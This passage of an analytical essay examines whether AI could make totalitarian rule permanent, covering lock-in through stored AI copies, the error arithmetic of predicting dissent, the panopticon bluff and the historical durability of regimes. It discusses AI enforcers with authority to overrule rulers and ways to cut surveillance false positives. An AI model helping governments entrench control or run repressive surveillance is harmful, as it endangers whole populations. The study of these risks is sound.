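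A successful coup wouldn't necessarily loosen control either. The new ruler would inherit the same machines, and the population would be no better able to resist him than it was to resist his predecessor.

### Whether the economy would still need willing people

Until AI can do every job, even a government with robot soldiers needs people to repair power lines and unload ships, and those people can strike or work badly. Amodei thinks democracy ultimately rests on this need for workers, and he worries that the implicit bargain between governments and their people may break down if AI ends that need. Mowshowitz, who is more pessimistic, expects the population to lose its economic leverage and doubts that any distribution of wealth would prevent this.

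People can also damage things they don't operate. A mine run by robots depends on roads, cables and pumps that its neighbours can reach. If most of them were hostile and prepared to use violence, the government might be unable to guard everything unless it was willing to kill them or drive them out. On this view, even a ruler who needed nobody's labour would need people to tolerate him.

The ruler might be able to buy that tolerance. Finnveden and colleagues note that a society with AGI could be incredibly rich, and that stability would be more attractive if everyone could also live in great material comfort. People might take the money and still resent the ruler, but fewer of them would risk their lives to blow up a pump. A crueller ruler might prefer to have loyal machines clear the valley of its people.

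### Outliving the ruler

Caplan pays particular attention to what happens when a dictator dies. In extracts from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), an economics website, he notes that the main totalitarian governments did not last long. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's. Caplan asks whether such governments are short-lived by nature or only were by accident. If it was an accident, later dictators could learn from what happened.

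Caplan writes in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that a stable dictatorship attracts cautious careerists, who after two generations vastly outnumber the bloodthirsty true believers. A government can therefore soften as careerists rise to the top, without anyone overthrowing it. Luck also matters, since another fanatic might have followed Mao.

In his chapter, Caplan also argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler who accepted obedience without belief could be much less brutal and might provoke less resentment.

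Caplan concluded that the greatest technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could solve it. A dead ruler's wishes now survive in documents, which never cover everything, and in the memories of people with their own plans. An AI could instead spend years discussing difficult cases with the ruler. His government would store a copy of the AI and restart it from that copy whenever it needed a judgement, even decades later, so the AI would have no time to develop new opinions.

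Storing the copy accurately is the easy part, because the government can keep several duplicates and use whatever version most of them contain. If each duplicate independently has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, the chance that most are wrong is about 3 in 10,000 with three duplicates and about 1 in 100,000 with five. That chance keeps falling exponentially as the number of duplicates grows.

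That calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If the AI originally misunderstood the ruler, every copy would share the misunderstanding. According to Amodei, relying on some AI systems to restrain others has a similar problem, because developers train their systems in broadly similar ways and many of them could fail together.

An AI also has to keep learning to act competently, and what it learns might change its aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, or giving several copies different information and letting them vote. A government that feared change enough could forbid philosophical inquiry, or halt technological progress altogether, so that its AI never faced a question it hadn't already considered. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such a stagnant society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years.

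A ruler would find it harder to bind his heirs. If a stored AI only gives advice, an heir who dislikes the advice can switch it off. To prevent this, the ruler would have to give the AI control of the weapons and the authority to overrule the head of state. Many rulers would hesitate to build such a system because it could overrule them too.

Death may also matter less than Caplan thought. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power for only about four more years if people didn't age, because other things usually remove dictators first. But Sandberg measured time in office, while Caplan was concerned with how a system changes after its founder dies. A few deaths like Stalin's and Mao's could matter a great deal without changing the average much.

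### Having no rivals

Rivals can end a government by defeating it or by showing that people live better elsewhere. The Nazi regime, which Hitler meant to last a thousand years, ended after 12 because Germany lost a war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. A totalitarian state could try to shield its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. For example, Japan had almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, and its government began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

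A world government would not face this dilemma, so Caplan considers movement towards one the greatest political danger. He was arguing partly against people who want a world government to manage other global catastrophes.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They do not show that rivals will disappear. In 2026 the United States and China both have advanced AI and nuclear weapons, and neither looks likely to give control of its army to a shared institution.

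AI could change that in two ways. Amodei fears that a country with a lead in AI could use it to gain power over the others. Alternatively, rival states might make a lasting bargain, which they often can't do now because neither side trusts the other to keep its word. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that rivals could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise and then give those systems the military power to enforce it.

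Automated enforcement would also make a rival country's example less dangerous to a dictatorship. The Soviet government relied on officials who could envy West German shops. A government that used drones to enforce its rules would not need the help of citizens who envied their neighbours. The remaining danger from abroad would be war, which nuclear weapons may deter. A dictatorship could therefore become very hard to remove from one country even if it did not control any others.

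However, foreign powers would have one new opening. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about military threats to a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage where power is highly centralised. A hacker might be able to make a million drones turn round at once, which no foreign agent could persuade a million conscripts to do.

### Getting there

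People must build, buy and install machines before those machines can replace soldiers and officials. These people can refuse, and some have a selfish reason to. A general who helps automate the army makes himself unnecessary, and he may fear being removed, as other generals have been when rulers no longer needed them.

Automation could happen gradually, without a single decision that people could recognise and resist. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a dominant government could first make itself stable enough to last a few decades, then use that time to prepare to last a few centuries. Many of the tools also have other uses. Amodei treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, but he finds it harder to draw a line on autonomous weapons because democracies may need them for defence. A soldier who would never fire on a crowd might gladly help to install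 border drones that a later government could fly over the capital.

Leaders might also seek this kind of stability without wanting to be tyrants. If AGI made technology and politics change much faster, a person could live through several centuries' worth of upheaval. Finnveden and colleagues think leaders might then have to make their institutions far more stable just to keep their power and survive. Once they had done that, making the institutions last much longer might take little extra effort.

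Amodei proposes defences for the period before automation is complete. He wants democracies to stop selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to the Chinese government, limit their own governments' use of AI, and work towards an international taboo against its worst uses. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to governments. These measures all depend on officials, voters and engineers whom governments still need.

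### What is possible and what is likely

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether such institutions are feasible and says much less about whether anyone will build them. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution whose goal they couldn't change later. They also point out that stability can serve good ends, such as protecting basic rights, and that a government able to prevent revolutions could still let people change it by voting. They are confident in the arguments about storing information and withstanding outside threats, but less certain that AI can acquire the right aims and keep them.

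They do give one general reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. Just as a government with a fixed yearly chance of falling must eventually fall, a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a condition it can never leave will eventually enter one, though that condition need not be a dictatorship.

Caplan's chapter estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, a figure he quotes in a later Econlib post (2008). The estimate is unconditional, so it already allows for the possibility that no such government ever forms. It covers every route to such a government and is not a forecast about AI. Caplan calls it a guess about a complex question.

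*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified. This may be closer than it looks to Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over a thousand years. If the risk were the same in every century, Caplan's figure would be about half a per cent per century.

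The estimates are low partly because so many things have to go right for the ruler. If each of the four premises had an even chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. The difficulty of gaining such control in the first place would reduce it further. But Caplan's estimate leaves out a dictatorship that held a single country for two hundred years, which would need loyal machines and a way to deter invasion but not a world government.

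## Why predicting dissent produces errors, and whether better AI removes them

A government that can read everyone's messages still has to decide whom to arrest. Many people complain about the police but very few organise protests, and the two groups can look alike until a protest happens. Software can only estimate how likely each person is to become a threat, and some estimates will be wrong.

### The calibration dilemma

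Software that predicts dissent gives each person a risk score, and the government chooses the score at which the software flags someone as a threat. Lowering this threshold flags more harmless people (false positives), while raising it misses more real threats (false negatives). This is the calibration dilemma that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. Punishing harmless people, which they call collateral repression, gives those people and their families a reason to resent the government, while the opponents it misses remain free to organise.

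Software that predicts dissent produces mostly false positives because real opponents are rare. Suppose that a city of 1,000,000 people contains 100 real opponents, and that the software is right about 99 per cent of the opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else. It flags 99 of the opponents and 9,999 of the other 999,900 people, so only about 1 in 100 of the people it flags is a real opponent. Accuracy of 99 per cent does not show that the software is useful, because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99 per cent of the city.

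The government can change these numbers by moving the threshold. Suppose the scores of opponents and of harmless people each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the government raised the threshold until only one harmless person in 10,000 was flagged, the software would flag about 100 harmless people and still catch 82 opponents. If it lowered the threshold until the software missed only one opponent in a thousand, the software would flag about 59,000 harmless people. Most of the collateral repression therefore comes from trying to catch the last few opponents. A ruler who could tolerate 18 opponents at large would face a much milder dilemma than one who feared that any of them might start a revolt.

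Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten control around sensitive dates and then loosen it abruptly after a backlash, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. Their main example is China's sudden retreat from its covid restrictions after the White Paper protests. But those restrictions were designed to stop infections, so their reversal is weak evidence about software that predicts dissent.

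### Whether better AI removes the errors

The number of harmless people flagged depends on the software's error rate, which better AI could lower. If the software classified 99.99 per cent of each group correctly, it would catch practically all the opponents and flag only about 100 harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't solve the problem because no amount of processing power changes the arithmetic of rare events, but a lower error rate does change the result of that arithmetic.

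A government might get a similar result by adding a second check that is also 99 per cent accurate and acting only against people flagged by both. If the two checks make independent errors, the second flags about 98 of the 99 opponents and only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless people, so about half of those who remain are real opponents. A third independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 97 opponents and one harmless person.

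If the second check repeats the first one's errors, however, all 9,999 harmless people stay on the government's list. Even a partial overlap leaves many of them there. If every possible check would flag the same tenth of the false positives, and the second check clears 99 per cent of the others, about 1,090 harmless people remain alongside the 98 opponents.

Most surveillance data are more likely to repeat an error than correct it, because different records often describe the same behaviour. A man who visits his cousin every week will look like a conspirator if the cousin is organising a protest. His phone's location, the street cameras and the café's payment records all show the same meetings, so they can't show that he was only visiting family, but a recording of their conversations might.

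*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) describes a test by the political scientist Eddie Yang that supports this view. Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Training on more posts of the same kind barely improved accuracy, because their writers were already censoring themselves. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, improved it significantly.

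Yang tested censorship of posts, which is easier than identifying future organisers. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, also notes that political talk on Western platforms differs from the coded language people use inside China, and that in simulations, foreign data did not fully make up for the bias in domestic data. Still, today's language models learn from a great deal of uncensored text, so a government that uses one starts with some of the information Yang had to add.

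Better AI can also check alarms that would overwhelm human analysts. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a government must either let the software act alone, which turns its mistakes into arrests, or have people verify the alarms, which gives up much of its speed. If an officer spent two hours on each of the 10,098 people flagged in the imaginary city, checking them all would take about ten full-time officers a year. If the software produced a new list of that size every week, the checks would take more than 500 officers. At $10 per million tokens, an AI model could read a 100,000-token file on each person for about $10,000 in total.

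However, Law reports that human analysts still review the alerts from surveillance systems that China exports, and it is unclear whether AI has made China's domestic security much cheaper. Using AI to review the alerts removes the bottleneck of human review, but it clears harmless people only if it finds evidence that the original software did not have.

A government can also reduce false positives by searching fewer people. Suppose that half of the city's 100 opponents are among 10,000 people with ties to known organisers. Software that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 50 opponents and 100 harmless people. One in three people flagged would be a real opponent, instead of one in a hundred, but the government would miss the other 50 opponents.

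Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that some trade-off will remain, but they have not shown that it must stay large. They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. A government can last without being perfect, though, and with enough independent evidence its errors could become few enough to tolerate.

### How people and officials spoil the data

Software learns to recognise opponents from past cases, and opponents who know this can change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the police start treating an app as suspicious, organisers will delete it, and most of the people who still have it will be harmless.

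Censorship is an example of this contest. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before officials suppressed it. One user of the messaging app WeChat found that a joke about immortality he had sent a colleague never arrived. The censors blocked the topic once they knew about it, but the first people to discuss it got through. Law advises Chinese dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly, so that the government can't use their posts to teach its software the coded language people use at home.

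Evasion creates problems for the opposition too. An organiser who leaves his phone at home is harder to track, but he is also harder for his friends to reach. If hardly anyone else leaves a phone at home, doing so may attract attention. If a million strangers can understand a slogan, censors can learn it too. Better AI would help them learn it faster, so evasion would work best for small groups of friends and for protests that grow within hours.

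People who hide their views out of fear leave records that look loyal, so the data can mislead the software even when nobody is trying to outwit it. Yang's summary of the research in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the resulting loss of accuracy is especially large during political crises. In a crisis, people may say things they never dared to write before, so the software has few examples to learn from when the government needs it most.

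Officials can distort the records as well. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) describes how this happened under Stalin. In July 1937 his secret police prepared to eliminate supposed enemies across the Soviet Union, with a quota for each region. The police chief in Western Siberia proposed 10,924 people for execution and 15,036 for prison. Moscow set the quotas at 5,000 and 12,000. The chief had good reason to look zealous, so his figures may have reflected his ambition more than the number of enemies. Software trained on his case files would have wrongly flagged people across Western Siberia as enemies.

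Modern surveillance may let rulers bypass such officials. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that China's leaders increasingly see events through cameras and sensors instead of through reports from bureaucrats who want promotions. A local official can leave a riot out of his report, but he would find it harder to hide it from a camera that sends pictures straight to Beijing. But information from remote regions such as Tibet still passes through several layers of officials.

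A government can see an event without knowing what it will become. In 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres through the night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many of them carrying Chinese flags. Weber notes that the authorities had weeks to watch the rides with cameras and drones, but the rides still shocked them. They could count the cyclists on camera but could not tell from the footage whether a student fad would turn into a political movement.

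### Rulers misled by their own systems

Errors can also reinforce themselves. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI may feed an authoritarian leader's prejudices back to him as facts. The leader decides what the software should look for, the police collect data to find it, and the results seem to confirm what he already believed.

Suppose two districts contain equally many opponents, but by chance the police arrested 60 in the north last year and 40 in the south. Software that assigns patrols according to past arrests sends 60 per cent of them north. The police find opponents wherever they patrol, so they again arrest 60 people in the north and 40 in the south. The prediction appears correct, so nobody has a reason to question it. If the software sent nearly all the patrols to the district with more arrests, the southern opposition could grow almost unnoticed.

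Democracies make the same mistakes, but Farrell and colleagues argue that democracies can correct them more easily, because people whom an algorithm treats unfairly can protest and seek redress. Under an authoritarian government, the victims have more reason to keep quiet, and the officials who might notice the problem often share the software's biases.

A careful ruler could break the loop by sending some patrols to districts at random and comparing the results. This would work only if officers reported honestly and someone dared to tell him his theory was wrong. Farrell later described the bold arguments in *Spirals of Delusion* as "plausibility claims" and treated Yang's test as stronger evidence. Neither work shows that a misled government will fall, and a ruler can misjudge his people for years and stay in power if his enforcers keep obeying him.

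### Whether a ruler needs accurate predictions

A ruler may not care how many harmless people he punishes. Gregory and colleagues use a formal model to explain why Stalin's government killed and imprisoned so many harmless people. In the model, a revolt succeeds if opponents exceed a certain share of the people who remain free. The ruler knows roughly how many opponents there are but can't reliably tell who they are.

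Suppose that 100,000 of a million people are opponents and that the ruler is safe once opponents make up no more than 5 per cent of those still free. If the secret police classify 90 per cent of people correctly, only half of those they label as opponents are opponents. To be safe, the ruler has to remove about 111,000 people, including about 56,000 who are harmless. If the police classify 99 per cent correctly, he has to remove only about 58,000 people, including fewer than 5,000 who are harmless. Better AI would therefore spare many harmless people, but because the ruler in the model could secure his position by removing fewer people, he would also be more likely to choose repression over democracy.

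In the model, punishing a harmless man never turns his brother into an opponent, but Anastasopoulos and Lian think such resentment is the main harm from errors. A modest amount of it would be enough to support their argument. In the city with 100 opponents, arresting everyone on the list would mean 9,999 wrongful arrests. If one in a hundred of those arrests created a new opponent, the government would create about as many opponents as it caught.

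Those new opponents endanger the government only if they act and its enforcers fail to stop them. In 1930, Stalin's campaign against wealthier peasants set off 13,754 mass demonstrations involving about 2.5 million villagers, according to the secret police's count. Much of their anger was probably about the seizure of their farms, not mistaken arrests. The government suppressed the unrest with special forces and activists from the cities.

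Police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, have treated a computer system's flag as nearly sufficient grounds for detention. In one week in June 2017, a predictive policing system flagged 24,412 people as "suspicious", according to leaked briefings that the journalists' consortium ICIJ published as the China Cables. Police sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that police put 2,096 more under preventive surveillance and that another 5,508 were temporarily unavailable. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of detainees from the region's Aksu prefecture and found strong signs that, of the people the system flagged, police had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

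This system was useless for separating violent people from peaceful ones, but it helped the government intimidate a whole population. Uyghurs make up less than 1 per cent of China's people, so most soldiers and officials had no relatives among those it flagged. If similar software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone in China, about 14 million people would be affected, including many relatives of soldiers and police. A government can therefore tolerate far more errors when they fall on an isolated minority.

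Some of the most useful surveillance identifies people without predicting what they will do. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying known people and at confirming who a suspect is. After a protest, police can identify who attended instead of guessing who might. If 5,000 people gathered in a square and software named 99 per cent of them correctly, it would get only about 50 wrong. Weber describes systems that can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie, which would help police find where a protester went afterwards.

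Identifying protesters can also prevent later protests, because police can arrest them before the next one or leave them too frightened to return. The Muscovites whom police detained before holidays were already known from earlier demonstrations. A government can therefore avoid most of the base-rate problem, but only after people have protested once. Identification helps little against a first protest so large that the police can't arrest everyone they recognise.

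### The panopticon bluff

Surveillance can frighten people even when it works badly, so a government may exaggerate what its AI can do, a tactic known as a panopticon bluff. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people who believe the bluff censor themselves even where the government cannot detect what they say. Unpredictable punishment can add to the fear. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who studies China's use of data for social control, told ICIJ that part of the fear in Xinjiang comes from not knowing "when you're not OK".

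But randomness also weakens the reason to obey. Suppose a government punishes 90 per cent of dissenters and 1 per cent of everyone else. Obeying then lowers a person's risk of punishment by 89 percentage points. If it instead punishes 30 per cent of dissenters and 20 per cent of everyone else, obeying lowers that risk by only 10 points. People in the second situation may be more frightened overall, but they gain much less by obeying.

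The bluff is vulnerable because it depends on people believing that the surveillance works. A woman might be willing to join a march if her chance of being identified were below 50 per cent, but stay at home because she has heard that the cameras identify 90 per cent of marchers. If she learns that the true figure is 30 per cent, she will march. If thousands of people like her learn it at the same time, and each knows that the others have too, the government may face a large crowd with no warning. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that visible failures, such as China's misused health codes and Iran's ineffective cameras, can dispel fear in this way. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

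That research concerns people who can choose whether to use an algorithm's advice, whereas people cannot opt out of being policed. Failures of surveillance are also hard to see from outside. Someone who has escaped detection has good reason to keep quiet about it, and marchers who get home safely don't know whether the cameras missed them or the police will come later. A wrongful arrest may convince the neighbours that the government is careless or that it is ruthless.

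Anastasopoulos and Lian want activists to publicise the failures of surveillance systems so that people fear them less. This works only if the systems are weaker than people believe. If better AI raised the identification rate from 30 to 85 per cent, the woman would still stay at home after learning the true figure. If activists persuaded her that the old figure still applied, she would march and the police would probably identify her.

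## How long coercive governments have lasted and what ended them

Theoretical models can explain why a resented government might last for decades or fall within a week, but only the historical record shows how often each has happened. Every government in that record relied on people to carry out surveillance, arrests and shootings, so the record shows how durable control was before AI and which threats to a government AI would have to remove to make control last longer.

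### How long they have lasted

Measuring how long control lasts requires a rule for when it has ended. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, treat a regime as continuing as long as the same basic rules determine which group its leaders come from. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over, so the regime continued. Iran was a dictatorship both before and after the Shah fell in 1979, but clerics took power under different rules, so one regime ended and another began.

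By this definition, countries with more than a million people had 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median length of 14 years. The median was 8 years for military regimes, in which officers govern as a group, and personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments. About 13 per cent of military regimes ended in any given year, compared with about 2 per cent of monarchies. At 2 per cent a year, half of a group of monarchies would still be in power after 34 years.

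Autocracies that came from a social revolution have lasted unusually long. In such a revolution, a mass movement violently overthrows the old government, the state collapses and the new rulers try to remake society. Levitsky and Way's *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (2022) counted 20 such governments among 355 autocracies since 1900. Of the revolutionary governments, 71 per cent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) puts the average lifespan at nearly 40 years for revolutionary governments and 15 years for the others. If the risk of falling were the same every year, the 30-year figures would imply that about 1.1 per cent of revolutionary governments fell each year, and about 5.4 per cent of the rest.

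Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars that revolutions provoke. The new rulers seize property or attack a religion, and the people they threaten fight back, often with foreign help. Seventeen of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Some of the new governments lost and soon fell, like Hungary's communist government of 1919, which lasted only months. Those that won had leaders who had learned to stay united, a new army and police under the party's own commanders, and no rival organisations left.

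The Soviet Union in June 1941 shows how much a coercive government can survive. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion, and his army was disintegrating. When a few senior colleagues went to see him at his country house, by one account he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They left him in charge, and Soviet communism lasted another half-century.

Twenty cases are not many, but the difference remains after Levitsky and Way control for wealth, economic growth, oil and the type of regime. Their explanation is harder to test. They take the lack of any revolt during Stalin's purges as a sign that the Soviet elite was cohesive, but it could also mean that the elite was terrified.

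If they are right, AI could give an ordinary dictator two of the three advantages that revolutionaries got from war. Machines could serve as loyal enforcers, and surveillance could help him break up rival organisations. It is less obvious how AI would make his ministers loyal to one another.

### Who removed the rulers

By Svolik's count, insiders removed more than two-thirds of the dictators who fell, and coups remain the most common ending even after excluding leaders who held office for less than a year. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, which covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds from 1789 to 2016, also finds that coups are among the most common endings, along with changes guided by the people in power.

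A ruler's fall often leaves the system of control in place. Geddes and colleagues find that autocratic regimes survive the fall of their leader about half the time, and that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in autocracies have led to democracy. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy.

However, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the share of dictators ousted by coups has fallen since the Cold War, while protest has become a more common cause. One reason is that fewer autocracies are military regimes. The share was 38 per cent between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10 per cent when the essay was written, a few years after the Arab Spring. Svolik's totals begin in 1946, so they may overstate the threat that coups pose to today's rulers compared with protest.

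Rulers also differ in how hard they fight to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues report that 69 per cent of personalist dictators were exiled, imprisoned or killed after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. A ruler who expects to die if he resigns has good reason to order his troops to shoot. More than 80 per cent of personalist regimes ended through some kind of force.

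### Whether mass protest still works

Erica Chenoweth and the political scientist Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to remove a government between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns reached their goal within a year of their peak, compared with about a quarter of the armed ones. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that Chenoweth had doubted in 2006 that unarmed protest was as effective as its advocates believed.

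A larger count gives similar overall results but shows a recent decline. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) covers 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019, of which 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded outright. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that mass movements for democracy have failed about 90 per cent of the time since 2010. That figure excludes movements with other goals, so it is not directly comparable.

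In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the falling success rate of nonviolent campaigns mainly to the movements themselves. Campaigns in the 1990s drew an average of 2.7 per cent of the population at their peak, compared with 1.3 per cent since 2010. Organisers have relied on marches, which are easy to organise on social media, and neglected strikes, which do more damage. Organising online also makes it easier for the police to watch them. More than half of recent nonviolent movements had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and violence gives governments an excuse for a crackdown.

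By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the security forces, whose members now defect less often, according to Harvard Magazine. When crowds converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that Slobodan Milošević resign, police ignored an order to fire, and some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. Governments have since trained soldiers to resist such sympathies, purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, and borrowed troops from abroad. Saudi Arabia, for example, supplied Bahrain with soldiers who were unlikely to have relatives among the protesters.

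The newest study, *Only a moment in time* (Gleditsch, Dahl and colleagues, 2026), challenges part of this account. It covers autocracies from 1900 to 2019 and uses a statistical model that lets the effect of protest change over time. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl, in *Mass protests that led to regime change had their heyday*, mass protest made democracy more likely only from the early 1980s until about 2011. Before 1980 it helped to bring rulers down, but other autocrats often replaced them, as in Ethiopia in 1974. From the Arab Spring to 2019, protest had no systematic link even with the fall of a regime.

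The rise and fall in protest's effectiveness did not match trends in the size of campaigns, the diversity of participants or the level of repression, though Rudolfsen and Dahl admit that their measures of all three are crude. They suspect that governments have become better at identifying key opponents, that Western countries now care less about democracy abroad, and that autocrats help one another more, but their data could not settle whether any of these explanations is right. The decline itself looks fairly solid, because about ten of the campaigns that failed after 2010 would have had to succeed to shrink it substantially.

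AI can't have started this decline, which began around 2010, before face recognition worked well enough for routine policing, but AI might help prolong it.

A further problem is that protests may bring down only governments that were already failing. Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups* (2026), an opinion piece by two writers who grew up in Putin's Russia, notes that President Eduard Shevardnadze of Georgia couldn't even pay his police, so they had little reason to defend him when protesters came. Chenoweth replies to this kind of objection that nonviolent campaigns do better than violent ones even after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression. That is a good reason to choose nonviolence over violence, but it is weaker evidence that nonviolent protest can defeat a government whose police are loyal and well paid.

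Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* offers some evidence about when enforcers stop obeying. It covers thousands of groups whose cooperation rulers need, including businesses, unions, churches and security forces, and finds that they were more likely to stop complying when opposition was broad and when they had close social ties to the opponents. Borrowed troops have few such ties, and machines used as enforcers would have none.

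### East Germany, where the government was well informed

The Stasi, with its dense network of informants, knew a good deal about the opposition in 1989. In June it told the party leadership that there were about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It also knew that the public mood was bad. On 31 August its chief, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether there was about to be another uprising like that of 17 June 1953, which Soviet tanks had crushed. One colonel assured him that there was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it.

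But most of the people who brought down the government were not on the Stasi's list of activists. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans in September, and tens of thousands left. Others began to gather in Leipzig on Monday evenings. *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, by cmarmitage, recounts Susanne Lohmann's study of 42 of these demonstrations. The angriest people came first, when repression was most likely, and more cautious people followed. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched, 28 times the Stasi's figure for active opponents in the whole country.

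The government could have used force. Police had beaten and arrested demonstrators in several cities days before, and the leadership had publicly supported the Chinese government after it shot protesters in Beijing that June. Several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen were waiting in Leipzig. But some militiamen had failed to report for duty, and the crowd was larger than the authorities had expected. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. The district's acting party chief phoned Berlin for instructions, and Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, promised to call back. Before he did, the local leadership told its forces to pull back and act only in self-defence. The Soviet troops who had saved the government in 1953 stayed in their barracks.

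A month later, a muddled announcement about travel rules sent crowds to the Berlin Wall. Harald Jäger, a Stasi officer in charge at one of the crossings, could not get a clear order from his superiors and opened the gate.

Better surveillance would probably have changed little, because the government already knew who its opponents were and had been warned of unrest. Automated enforcement might have changed more, since leaders might have given the order sooner if they were certain it would be obeyed. But it would not have resolved their indecision about whether to kill large numbers of people without Soviet support and while the country owed Western lenders a great deal of money.

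### What the spying left behind

The Stasi failed to save the government, but its spying seems to have done decades of harm to the people it watched. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch measured the harm in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021). They could not simply compare heavily and lightly watched places, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already poor or distrustful.

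They therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Each district's Stasi office had some freedom to decide how many informants to recruit, so two similar counties a few kilometres apart could have different numbers of them. If two such counties had similar farms and factories before the war, but people in the one with more informants trusted others less after reunification, the spying is a plausible cause.

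People in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and institutions less in the years after 1990. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The design is persuasive as long as nothing else that matters changed at the same borders. The economists accounted for differences that existed before the war, but they could not completely rule out the effects of other decisions by district governments.

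Distrust of this kind would have helped the government while it lasted, since people who suspect their neighbours find it harder to organise. The lost income would have hurt the government, because East Germans could see on West German television how much better people lived there. AI surveillance might not do the same damage. An informant was often a colleague or a friend, so discovering one taught people that friends could betray them. People who learn that a computer has read their messages may distrust their phones but still trust their friends.

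### North Korea, which survived famine and two successions

North Korea's government has been in power since 1948 and has survived the kinds of shocks that have brought down other governments. In the 1990s, after Soviet aid ended, a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people in a country of little more than 20 million, and some estimates exceed two million deaths. The founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, as the crisis was growing. His son Kim Jong Il had been the known heir for 14 years, but Kim Jong Un took over in 2011 only about 15 months after appearing in public as the likely successor.

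It is hard to know how many North Koreans resent their government, because most of the evidence comes from people who escaped, and they are likely to be unhappier than those who stayed. But a starving population had plenty of reason for resentment, and that resentment did not lead to a revolt because the government had blocked the later steps between the two.

North Koreans could not easily learn what others thought, since the state sold radios that received only its own stations, and a complaint to the wrong person could send a whole family to a prison camp. Acting together was even harder, because every household belongs to a neighbourhood unit whose head reports on it, and people need permission to travel to another county. During the famine, hungry people spent their days looking for food, and many survived by trading in illegal markets, which the government largely tolerated. The markets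 weakened the government's control of the economy but gave people a way to get food without rebelling.

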